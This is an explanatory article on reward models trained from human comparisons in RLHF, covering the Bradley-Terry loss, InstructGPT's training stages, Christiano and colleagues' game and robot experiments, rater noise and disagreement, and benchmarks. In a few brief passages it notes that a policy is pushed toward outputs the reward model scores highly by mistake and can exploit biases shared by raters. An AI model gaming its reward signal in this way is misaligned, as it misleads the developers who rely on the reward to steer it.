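# Reward models trained on human comparisons as a training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback

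## Why human feedback needs a stand-in during training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards what people prefer when nobody can write that preference down as a formula. People compare two of the system's outputs and pick the better one. Engineers train a neural network, the reward model, to predict those picks, and it then scores the system's outputs in place of people. Researchers developed the method on video games and simulated robots. It is now best known for helping turn language models, which on their own only continue a given text, into assistants that follow instructions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time.

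In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It tries something, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but most things people want done have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

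Training can require too many rewards for a person to practically give each one. A system may need millions of samples to learn one video game, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), a survey of ways people can guide such systems. The contractors whom Christiano and colleagues hired took three to five seconds to compare two short video clips. At four seconds each, a million comparisons would take one person about 1,100 hours, more than half a working year. Comparing two long written answers takes minutes, and at two minutes each, a million comparisons would take about seventeen working years. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the amount of human feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude before training such systems on it would be practical.

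The other obvious remedy is demonstration, in which people do the task and the system copies them. This works where people can do the task, but fails for, say, a robot with many joints and a body unlike ours, which a person can watch and judge but hardly steer. A system that learns from people's judgments can also outperform them. Zhang and colleagues report a 2018 experiment in which a system that learned from people's approval and disapproval became better at the task than the people who had trained it.

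### The parts of a training run

The system being trained is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word, so the policy also assigns a probability to every complete answer. For example, after "The capital of France is", a policy might give "Paris" a probability of 95% and divide the rest among other words.

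Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to reproduce example outputs. For example, a contractor writes a good letter of complaint to a landlord, and the training raises the probability of that letter, word by word, when a user asks for one. The procedure does not evaluate the letters the model would have written without this training.

Reinforcement learning usually relies on on-policy sampling, which means training on outputs drawn from the current version of the policy. This is the more fundamental reason why hiring more people does not remove the bottleneck in human feedback. Each update changes what the policy produces, so existing judgments may concern outputs it no longer gives, and people have to supply new ones during training.

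Policy-gradient training is the usual way of turning rewards into updates. The policy produces several outputs, each output receives a reward, and the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make the better ones more probable. In its simplest form the update follows the average of

(r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x),

where x is the prompt, y an answer, r the reward, π the policy, ∇ the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and b a baseline such as the average reward. If four answers to one question score 2, 4, 5 and 9, the baseline is 5. The update then pushes the last answer up strongly, the first down, the second down a little, and leaves the third alone. The formula needs one number per answer and is indifferent to where the number comes from. A person, a program or another neural network can supply it, and this is what makes a stand-in possible at all.

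A policy trained to maximize reward can drift far from where it started. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far. It is the average of log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over answers y that the trained policy π gives to a question x, where π₀ is the starting policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. If a policy answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time before training and nine times in ten afterward, the KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

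Developers commonly subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward, so that the policy maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The subtracted term is the KL penalty, and β sets its weight. In the same example, suppose "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0. With β = 1, the policy does best by answering "yes" about 73% of the time, because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the reward. With β = 0.1, the best rate is almost 100%. The developer can therefore use β to limit how far training moves the policy, but the penalty does not distinguish good changes from bad ones.

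One can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a question, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. The demand for scores is just as heavy here. If n is sixteen, a human panel could not keep up with judging sixteen answers for every question a user asks.

### The three stages

The procedure that became standard for language models has three stages. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes them for InstructGPT, a family of models the company made from its earlier language model GPT-3.

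The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI collected prompts customers had submitted, paid labelers to write good responses to them, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the results. The later stages therefore start with a policy whose outputs are at least attempts at the task, so they are worth comparing.

In the second stage, the labelers ranked several model outputs for each prompt instead of writing answers themselves, and they worked on a larger set of prompts than before. OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict which output a labeler would prefer. Lambert's *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of the same textbook, describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small extra layer on top that turns its internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number. Training widens the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, using a 1952 formula known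 as the Bradley-Terry model.

The third stage is reinforcement learning against the reward model's score. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a policy-gradient algorithm updates the policy. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which restrains how far any single update can move the policy. The system then discards the answers, the updated policy writes new ones, and the cycle repeats. All the human labour is in the first two stages. Nobody has to read the answers in the third, so it can run for as long as the developer is willing to pay for computing. In Lambert's description, the reward model takes the place of the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning by returning the rewards. However, developers train the reward model and can retrain it, whereas a game's scoring rule is fixed.

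OpenAI's labelers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, even though the whole procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data of the original training. This comparison somewhat overstates the reward model's contribution, because GPT-3 had gone through none of the three stages and all three contributed to the gain. Models trained only on customers' tasks also got worse at some academic tests, which OpenAI calls an alignment tax. Mixing a small amount of GPT-3's original training text into the third stage reduced this decline more effectively than a heavier KL penalty.

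### Earlier attempts

People had been training machines by approval and disapproval for years before this, and the simplest designs fed the human signal straight into the learning algorithm. In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues trained the controller of a simulated prosthetic arm to turn electrical signals from muscles into elbow and wrist movements. A user watched the arm on a screen, with its target position overlaid as a 3D model, and pressed keys to give a reward of 0.5 or −0.5. Pressing nothing gave a reward of zero. The controller updated every 5 milliseconds, much faster than a person can press keys, so the algorithm let the effect of each key press fade over the steps that followed.

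After 300,000 steps and less than ten minutes of the user's attention, the arm followed its targets most of the time, and it also did so on muscle recordings from a different day. But the task involved only two joints and three target postures. In designs like this, the system learns only during episodes in which the trainer is giving feedback, and Christiano and colleagues judged that infeasible for video games that take thousands of hours of play to learn.

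A second difficulty is that the scores people give depend on how well the learner is currently doing, as MacGlashan and colleagues showed experimentally in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). A clumsy first attempt may be praised when the same movement a week later would not be. The paper introduced COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm that interprets feedback as how much better or worse an action is than the policy's current behaviour. The researchers used it to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. This dependence makes it harder to replace the person with a learned model, because the scores go out of date as the learner improves. Comparisons avoid part of the problem because a rater can say which of two clips is better without a standard for what deserves a 7.

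Learning a model of the trainer predates both systems. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone did it in TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The trainer presses keys to mark behavior as good or bad, and supervised learning fits a function that predicts the trainer's response to any action in any situation. The program then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. The model does not change when the trainer is silent, since silence may only mean that the trainer has looked away or is satisfied. The program can therefore keep acting on the trainer's presumed wishes after the trainer has left.

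*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) reported that a program trained by human approval cleared more than 50 lines per game of Tetris by its third game. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) repeated the test with nine trainers and reported an average of about 66 lines, again by the third game. Most trainers stopped by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the program further. Methods that learned from the game's own score cleared little or nothing at that point, but the best of them reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Human approval thus led to faster early learning but lower final scores. The lower scores may be partly due to the design, in which the program chose the action it predicted would earn the most immediate approval and did not use the learned function as a reward for long further practice.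 Knox and Stone also suspected, without testing it, that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, as the COACH experiments later found.

Meanwhile, other researchers had begun to ask for comparisons instead of scores. In *APRIL* (2012), Akrour and colleagues learned a reward from people's preferences between whole runs of behaviour. The tasks were small, with at most four degrees of freedom, and the reward had to be a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Wilson and colleagues, also in 2012, asked for comparisons of short clips, which take raters less time to judge. But their raters were simulated using the same statistical model that the method assumed, so the experiments could not show whether it would work with real people. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues scaled up what they describe as the same basic approach as *APRIL*, using deep neural networks for both the policy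 and the reward model, with human feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did.

### Reward models beside other rewards

Human comparisons are no longer the only source of reward for language models, and other sources suit some tasks better. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compares RLHF with two alternatives. Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, for example against a known solution, and are used mostly for mathematics and programming. Rubric-based rewards are for open-ended tasks. A language model grades an answer against a list of explicit criteria, and the grades are combined into one number, so the training depends heavily on the quality of the grader. Even in mathematics and programming, an automatic check may not be enough, since developers may also want to reward style, consistency or a sensible length. Language models that act as judges could in principle replace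 reward models entirely, but Lambert finds that they tend to do worse than trained reward models on tests designed for this task. Reward models trained on comparisons are therefore still used mainly where quality is a matter of human preference and no program can check it.

There is some evidence that reward models learn more than the habits of the particular people who trained them. When OpenAI trained reward models on the choices of some labelers, the models predicted other labelers' choices well, though the company cautioned that broader groups of users needed more study. That test used the kind of outputs the labelers had been comparing. Reinforcement learning then produces different outputs, because it pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. A human judge might notice that something had gone wrong, but the reward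 model is used so that training can run without one.

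## Turning comparisons into a numerical reward

A comparison records which of two outputs a person picked, whereas policy-gradient training needs a number for each output. The Bradley-Terry model connects the two. It assumes that every output has a hidden strength p, and that a person picks output A over output B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). An output three times as strong as its rival therefore wins three times in four. Writing each strength as p = e^r, as Lambert does, turns this into a formula about rewards:

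P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. If two outputs have equal rewards, the model predicts that people will pick each one half the time. If the rewards differ by 1, it predicts that people will pick the higher-scored output 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. Each extra point multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. A reward difference of 1 corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

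### Fitting the scores

Training looks for the scores that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. If a person shown a prompt x chose answer y_c and rejected answer y_r, the cross-entropy loss for that comparison is

L = −log σ(Δ), where Δ = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r).

Its gradient with respect to the reward model's parameters is

∇L = −(1 − σ(Δ)) · [∇r(x, y_c) − ∇r(x, y_r)].

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's. The factor 1 − σ(Δ) is the model's predicted probability that the person would prefer the rejected answer, so the worst predictions cause the largest changes.

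| Gap Δ (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted probability of the actual choice | Loss | Factor 1 − σ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

For example, suppose the two scores can move independently and the step size is 1. If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the prediction was right. One step moves the scores to 2.27 and 0.73, and the predicted probability of the person's choice rises from 73% to 82%. If the chosen answer scores 1 and the rejected one scores 2, the prediction was wrong, and one step moves the scores to 1.73 and 1.27. The gap between the scores changes by 1.46 instead of 0.54, and the probability rises from 27% to 61%.

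In a real network the scores share parameters, so a training step on one letter of complaint also changes the scores of other letters. This lets a reward model score answers that nobody has judged, but it also means that a mistaken label affects more than one answer. The factor that scales each step never quite reaches zero, so further passes over the same comparisons keep widening the score gaps between answers that are already ranked correctly, which contributes to overtraining.

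The same loss can handle ties and split votes. Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as equally good and counted this as half a vote for each, so the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. They dropped pairs that raters said they could not compare. If seven of ten raters prefer A, the loss is lowest when A's score is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, above B's, which gives A a 70% predicted chance of being preferred. Training on the majority's choice alone would treat the ten raters as unanimous. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) tests both vote shares and majority choices as labels on datasets in which several people judged each pair.

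Raters also make mistakes, and the basic formula gives these too much weight. When the two outputs' rewards differ by 5, it gives a 99.3% chance that the rater picks the better output, so a mistaken choice produces a loss of 5. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. The predicted probability then never exceeds 95%, and the same mistake produces a loss of about 2.9.

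### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the gaps between the scores, so it does not change any prediction. The added amount can differ between prompts, because people compare answers to the same prompt. The comparisons alone therefore cannot show that a recipe scored 5 is better than a poem scored 3.

Adding a constant to every score often does no harm in policy training. If four answers to a prompt score 2, 4, 5 and 9, adding 100 to each raises their average from 5 to 105, and subtracting the average as a baseline gives the same update as before. But a baseline averaged over many prompts does not cancel offsets that differ between prompts, so developers normalise the scores. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI shifted the reward scores for InstructGPT so that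 the answers written by its labelers averaged zero.

Christiano and colleagues also rescaled the rewards to a constant standard deviation. This discards information, because the comparisons determine the scale under the Bradley-Terry model, where a reward gap of 1 means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. But rescaling makes the effect of the KL penalty more predictable, because doubling every reward is equivalent to halving the penalty's weight β. The variance of the rewards across a policy's likely answers also affects how quickly the policy learns.

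The missing zero point matters more in games and robotics, where the reward model scores each step. If two clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the difference between their totals or the predicted preference, so comparisons of equal-length clips can't be used to determine the right constant. But if an episode can end early, a positive constant rewards the policy for lasting longer and a negative one rewards it for finishing sooner.

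### From a language model to a reward model

The last layer of a language model gives a score to every word or piece of a word that could come next. To make the InstructGPT reward model, OpenAI took a model that had been through supervised fine-tuning, removed this layer and trained the network to output one number instead. The replacement layer usually computes a weighted sum of the entries of h(x, y), the network's internal representation at the end of the answer:

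r(x, y) = w · h(x, y).

The rest of the network starts with what it already learned about language, so the comparisons mainly have to teach it what people prefer.

OpenAI used reward models with 6 billion parameters, even for its 175-billion-parameter policy, because this saved compute and training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable. Its labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, and when OpenAI shuffled them into a single dataset, the reward model overfitted within one pass. Averaging the loss over all the pairs from a prompt in one update prevented the overfitting.

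Christiano and colleagues added up the predicted rewards of the steps in each clip of behaviour and applied the same formula to the totals. If the steps of one clip have rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the steps of another have rewards of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the totals are 1.0 and 0.5, and the model predicts that raters will choose the first clip 62% of the time. A single judgment doesn't show which step made the difference, so the network has to learn that from many clips that contain similar steps. Using a plain sum assumes that raters do not care when in the clip something good happens, which is a mild assumption for clips of one or two seconds.

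### Why people compare instead of scoring

Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people could give comparisons more easily than numerical scores, and that comparisons were just as useful for learning what people wanted. Comparisons are also easier to give than demonstrations because, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, telling a good answer from a bad one takes much less skill than writing a good one. But a comparison only shows which answer is better, so the chosen answer may still be wrong.

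Many interfaces record how strong a preference is, for example on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Scales with an even number of points rule out ties. Developers mostly reduce these ratings to a simple choice before training. For Llama 2, Meta kept the strength by subtracting a margin from the gap between the two responses' scores in the loss, so that a strong preference required a wider gap. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the training data grew.

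The case against scores is partly practical. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, note that scoring answers one at a time has worked better in some research, but they used comparisons because they could not hold their human and AI labelers to one standard. *TrustRoboReward* (2026), on reward models for robots, offers indirect support for comparisons. On 1,000 test cases, its model's pairwise judgments had a rank correlation of 0.55 with human preferences, against 0.42 for its single scores, though human judges may differ from the model.

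### Noise in the judgments

Training pairs are often hard to judge because both outputs come from the same policy and resemble each other. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to language models, reported that such pairs had no clear right answer and that agreement was low. In the InstructGPT project, the labelers who supplied the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group agreed 77.3%.

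The same person may also judge a comparison differently at different times. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, had ten people repeat some comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. These are rough estimates from 75 comparisons, but the researchers found the slight preferences too unreliable to use in their tests.

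Labeler agreement limits how accurate a reward model can be, but the limit is often higher than the agreement rate. Suppose that on every pair, each labeler independently has an 84% chance of picking the more popular answer. Two labelers then agree on 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of pairs, but a model that always predicts the more popular answer matches a labeler's choice 84% of the time. If labelers are instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, with the same 73% agreement overall, the best possible model matches only 73% of choices. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed about 73% of the time, so the limit for them was probably between 73% and 84%.

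OpenAI's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labelers whose judgments they were trained on. *TASTE* (2026) directly estimates the limit on this kind of accuracy for graphic design. On average, a designer on a five-person panel agreed with the majority 74.1% of the time, and the paper treats any model accuracy above 78% on this data as a likely sign of error.

### Accuracy on current benchmarks

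*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced a widely used test of reward models against human choices. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) listed scores on this test between about 52% and 71% for reward models and language models acting as judges, where guessing gives 50%. Liu and colleagues had already reported 77.3% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and 79.8% for an experimental version. The InstructGPT figure comes from different people and prompts, so the difference between it and these scores does not measure progress since 2022.

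Accuracy also varies by subject. In *DualEval* (2026), a public reward model predicted the human choice in 57% of coding comparisons and 71% of mathematics comparisons. A proprietary model reached 74% and 88%. The test left out ties, which makes the task easier.

Other benchmarks measure correctness instead of preference. In most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. The best model in the results, built by Liu and colleagues, averaged 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on judging whether an answer obeys a precise instruction, such as avoiding a certain letter. One section uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than any gap among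 the right ones. Otherwise training might push a policy towards "red" and away from "green", though both are correct.

A reward model's high benchmark score does not guarantee a good policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among the top models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with RLHF results. Malik and colleagues report that their newer benchmark predicts best-of-n results well, but they still advise against simply choosing the top scorer for RLHF. Results can be much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different families of language models.

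Better labels have recently helped more than changes to the formula. Liu and colleagues used only the Bradley-Terry loss and focused on improving the data. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve on their starting model, but adding checked ones did. Reversing the labels of comparisons that had failed the checks helped further, which suggests that many of those labels were backwards. In a smaller experiment, labelers who saw only the conversation and two answers raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 points for labelers who had detailed guidelines, search engines and AI tools. Some of these benchmarks measure factual correctness, where such tools help most, so the gain may be smaller for matters of taste.

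### One scale for everyone

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people's choices are somewhat noisy and that all answers to a prompt fall on a single scale, so the gaps between them add up. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time.

No set of scores can reproduce cyclic preferences. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Such a cycle can arise even when every rater is consistent. If one third of raters rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Standard data collection rarely reveals cycles, because a dataset with one pair per prompt cannot contain any, and neither can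 a single labeler's ranking.

A more common problem is that raters disagree for good reasons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method: that people have a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining the judgments of people who disagree recovers the truth. The third fails if raters disagree because they value different things. Suppose three of five raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the pairs gives B the highest score, because B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. Without C in the data, A would come first.

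Ranking by average win rate is a voting rule called the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), cited by Wang and colleagues, showed that Bradley-Terry training implicitly follows this rule when raters differ in ways the model cannot observe. The order of A and B then depends on whether C is included, which is harder to defend than favoring B as a compromise that nobody ranks last.

How much disagreement reflects different values is hard to tell. Wang and colleagues examined MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair, and found that raters preferred different answers in 45.6% of cases. They interpret this as structured disagreement that a single score erases. But noise alone could produce a similar figure, since four raters who each independently pick the more popular answer 84% of the time would split on about half of all pairs. *Personalized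 RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict what individual users want, provides stronger evidence of differing tastes. The best model scored no higher than 76% in any subject area.

The main defence of a single scale is that a rough average may be good enough. The accuracy of OpenAI's reward models fell only from 72.4% on labelers in the training group to 69.6% on labelers outside it. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that crowdworkers and experts often disagreed about individual pairs but ranked six language models in the same order, because averaging over many pairs removed most of the disagreement. However, the paper estimates that the same amount of disagreement would have a 0.86 probability of changing a ranking of ten models, so the average is more reliable for large differences than for small ones. Averaging also doesn't remove biases that most raters share, which a policy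 can learn to exploit.

Wang and colleagues tested a reward model that produces a distribution of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. The distribution has several peaks more often when human raters disagree. A policy trained on the average of the distribution scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, a modest gain over the 73.6 achieved with the better of two conventional reward models. Because training used the average, the policy still received a single number for each answer.

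## Training game and robot agents with a few hundred comparisons

Christiano and colleagues tested reward models on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari video games. Every task had a reward function or a game score, which they hid from the policy during training and used afterwards to measure how much the policy had learned from comparisons alone.

### Three processes at once

The system runs three processes in parallel. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and a policy-gradient algorithm updates it to earn more predicted reward. The system selects pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's recent behaviour and sends them to a person, who picks the better clip. Supervised learning keeps refitting the reward model to these judgments, and each new version supplies the rewards for the policy's next updates. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes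 this as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it.

In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained policy moving at random. After that, the rate of comparisons fell to half its initial value after two million time steps and a third after four million. The reward model needs to be reasonably good from the start, but it also needs some later comparisons because the policy keeps reaching situations that no earlier clip covered. The reward models were tiny by later standards, and each one for the robots was a network with two layers of 64 units.

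Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, they were told to prefer the clip in which its body moved further to the right, with height as the tie-breaker. For the games, they played for five minutes and then chose the clip "in which better things happen".

The researchers removed other clues to the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens, and they stopped signalling to the policy when a robot fell over or a player lost a life, because such an ending reveals that something went wrong. They also dropped the robots' usual penalty for using too much force, since raters cannot see force in a video and the reward model therefore could not learn the penalty from their comparisons.

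### How well the policies did

With 700 human comparisons per task, the robot policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward, although training was less stable. The researchers also used a synthetic rater, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful. But on Ant, a four-legged robot, people did clearly better than the program. The instructions told them to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

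The Atari results were more mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained on only 3,300 synthetic comparisons matched or came close to agents trained on the true score. In Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained on synthetic comparisons eventually came close too, but learned more slowly. In SpaceInvaders and Breakout they never caught up, though they improved a good deal. Agents trained on human comparisons did about as well as those trained on the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse, and often about as well as those trained on 40% fewer synthetic ones.

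In Qbert, the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. Synthetic comparisons eventually worked there, so the problem was probably the human judgments rather than the method as a whole. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. In Enduro, a racing game, the policy trained on human comparisons beat one trained on the true score with the same algorithm. A policy that drives at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns any points to learn from, but human raters favoured clips in which the car got closer to overtaking. Leike and colleagues call the Enduro results superhuman.

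Each of these human results comes from a single run, while the synthetic results are averages of five runs for the robot tasks and three for the games. One of the researchers also supplied the comparisons for two of the robot tasks. Small gaps between human and synthetic raters therefore mean little, but the failure in Qbert and the gain in Enduro are large enough to take seriously.

The researchers then taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. Hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800. In Enduro, 1,300 comparisons taught the policy to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it. The evidence here is weaker because the researchers gave the comparisons themselves and could only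 judge the results by watching. For comparison, they also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). It multiplied the robot's backward roll by a weighted sum of its height and other measurements, and produced a backflip that was much less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

### How much human time the reward model saved

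An Atari run lasted 50 million time steps, and each clip covered 25 of them. The 5,500 comparisons therefore covered at most

5,500 × 2 × 25 = 275,000 steps,

or 0.55% of the run. In playing time, people watched about 5 hours out of more than 900.

Judging the whole run in pairs of clips would have taken a million comparisons, or about 1,100 hours at the contractors' pace. The 5,500 comparisons took about six hours, so by this count the reward model cut human effort by a factor of about 180. Christiano and colleagues estimated a reduction of roughly three orders of magnitude, which is reasonable if the alternative is a trainer who rewards each time step separately. The run had about 9,000 time steps for every comparison, so that trainer would have had to give about 9,000 times as many judgments.

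The reduction in human feedback was smaller for the backflip. The policy practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, and the 900 comparisons covered up to 45 minutes of it, or about 1%.

Christiano and colleagues also compared the cost of labour with the cost of computing. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, or $36 of work at the US minimum wage. Training took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor (GPU) and cost about $25. Free comparisons would have cut the total by only about 60%, and the researchers concluded that further reductions in human feedback already brought diminishing returns. At the same wage, 1,100 hours of judging would have cost about $8,000, more than 300 times the computing cost. These figures leave out the researchers' time.

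### Which parts of the design mattered

The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which were necessary, using synthetic comparisons in every test. Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, for example, gave poor results.

In the robot tasks, performance dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the clips with single frames, and matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons. The reward model learned more per comparison from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening, while for longer clips the judging time grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which this was true, so that raters spent little of their time working out what they were seeing.

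Another test replaced comparisons with scores. The program reported the exact total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, even though the scores had the advantage of being more precise than any a human could give. This is probably because rewards in those tasks vary widely in size, which makes the numbers hard to fit, whereas a comparison only requires the right order. In the Atari games, the researchers had already reduced each reward to little more than its sign, and neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

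The least successful component was the method for choosing which clips to show. The system trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons and used their average as the reward. It then drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, had each model predict the winner, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. For example, if the three models give the first clip a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of winning, a human answer will show which of them is wrong. If all three give it 50%, the answer will probably be less informative. In some tasks, however, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would improve the policy.

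The idea has since worked much better for language models. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model and gave its reward model 100 small add-on networks whose disagreement measures uncertainty. The policy writes sixteen answers to each prompt, and the system requests a comparison of the two answers on which the networks disagree most. When one prompt asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, the policy's answers included "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Comparing those two would have been uninformative, so the system chose "positive" and "Neutral" instead.

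With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. Part of the gain came from updating the reward model alongside the policy, as in 2017, whereas the ordinary version did not. A larger reward model, trained on real human feedback, simulated the raters. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold gain at a million comparisons, but this extends fitted curves far beyond the data. It is uncertain why disagreement helped here and sometimes hurt in 2017. One possible reason is that a hundred networks give a finer measure of uncertainty than three. Another is that two answers to one prompt are easier to compare than two clips that begin in different situations.

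### Why a learned reward sometimes beat the true one

With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the robot policies did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward, even though the comparisons contained no information that the true reward lacked. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes just before success. A comparison only shows which clip had the higher total reward, so the reward model gives some credit to everything that tends to appear in winning clips, including the steps that led up to the reward. This gives the policy useful feedback earlier.

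Human raters can add shaping of their own, as they did in Enduro. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers a theory of how this happens. Suppose a walker in a maze loses one point per step until it finds the exit. In one clip it takes two steps towards the exit, and in another, two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. But most people would pick the first clip, because in the second the walker adds four steps to its route, two going the wrong way and two coming back.

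This shortfall is the clip's regret. If people judge by regret, the reward model ends up learning how much each action loses compared with the best action available, a quantity known as the optimal advantage:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

Here V*(s) is the highest total reward achievable from situation s, and Q*(s, a) is the highest achievable after taking action a there. In the maze, a step towards the exit has an advantage of 0 and a step away has −2, so a policy trained on the advantage can learn which way to go from its first step. The true reward is −1 for both steps, so a policy trained on it has to reach the exit by chance before it can learn the direction.

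Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged. The best action in every situation earns 0 and every other action earns less, so a policy reaches the maximum total of 0 only by taking a best action each time. In 100 small grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm also learned faster from an advantage estimated from simulated comparisons than from the true reward. The simulated raters were designed to judge by regret, so this result shows what would happen if people did the same. The paper relies for evidence that they do on earlier work by some of the same researchers, in which regret predicted real people's choices better than total reward did.

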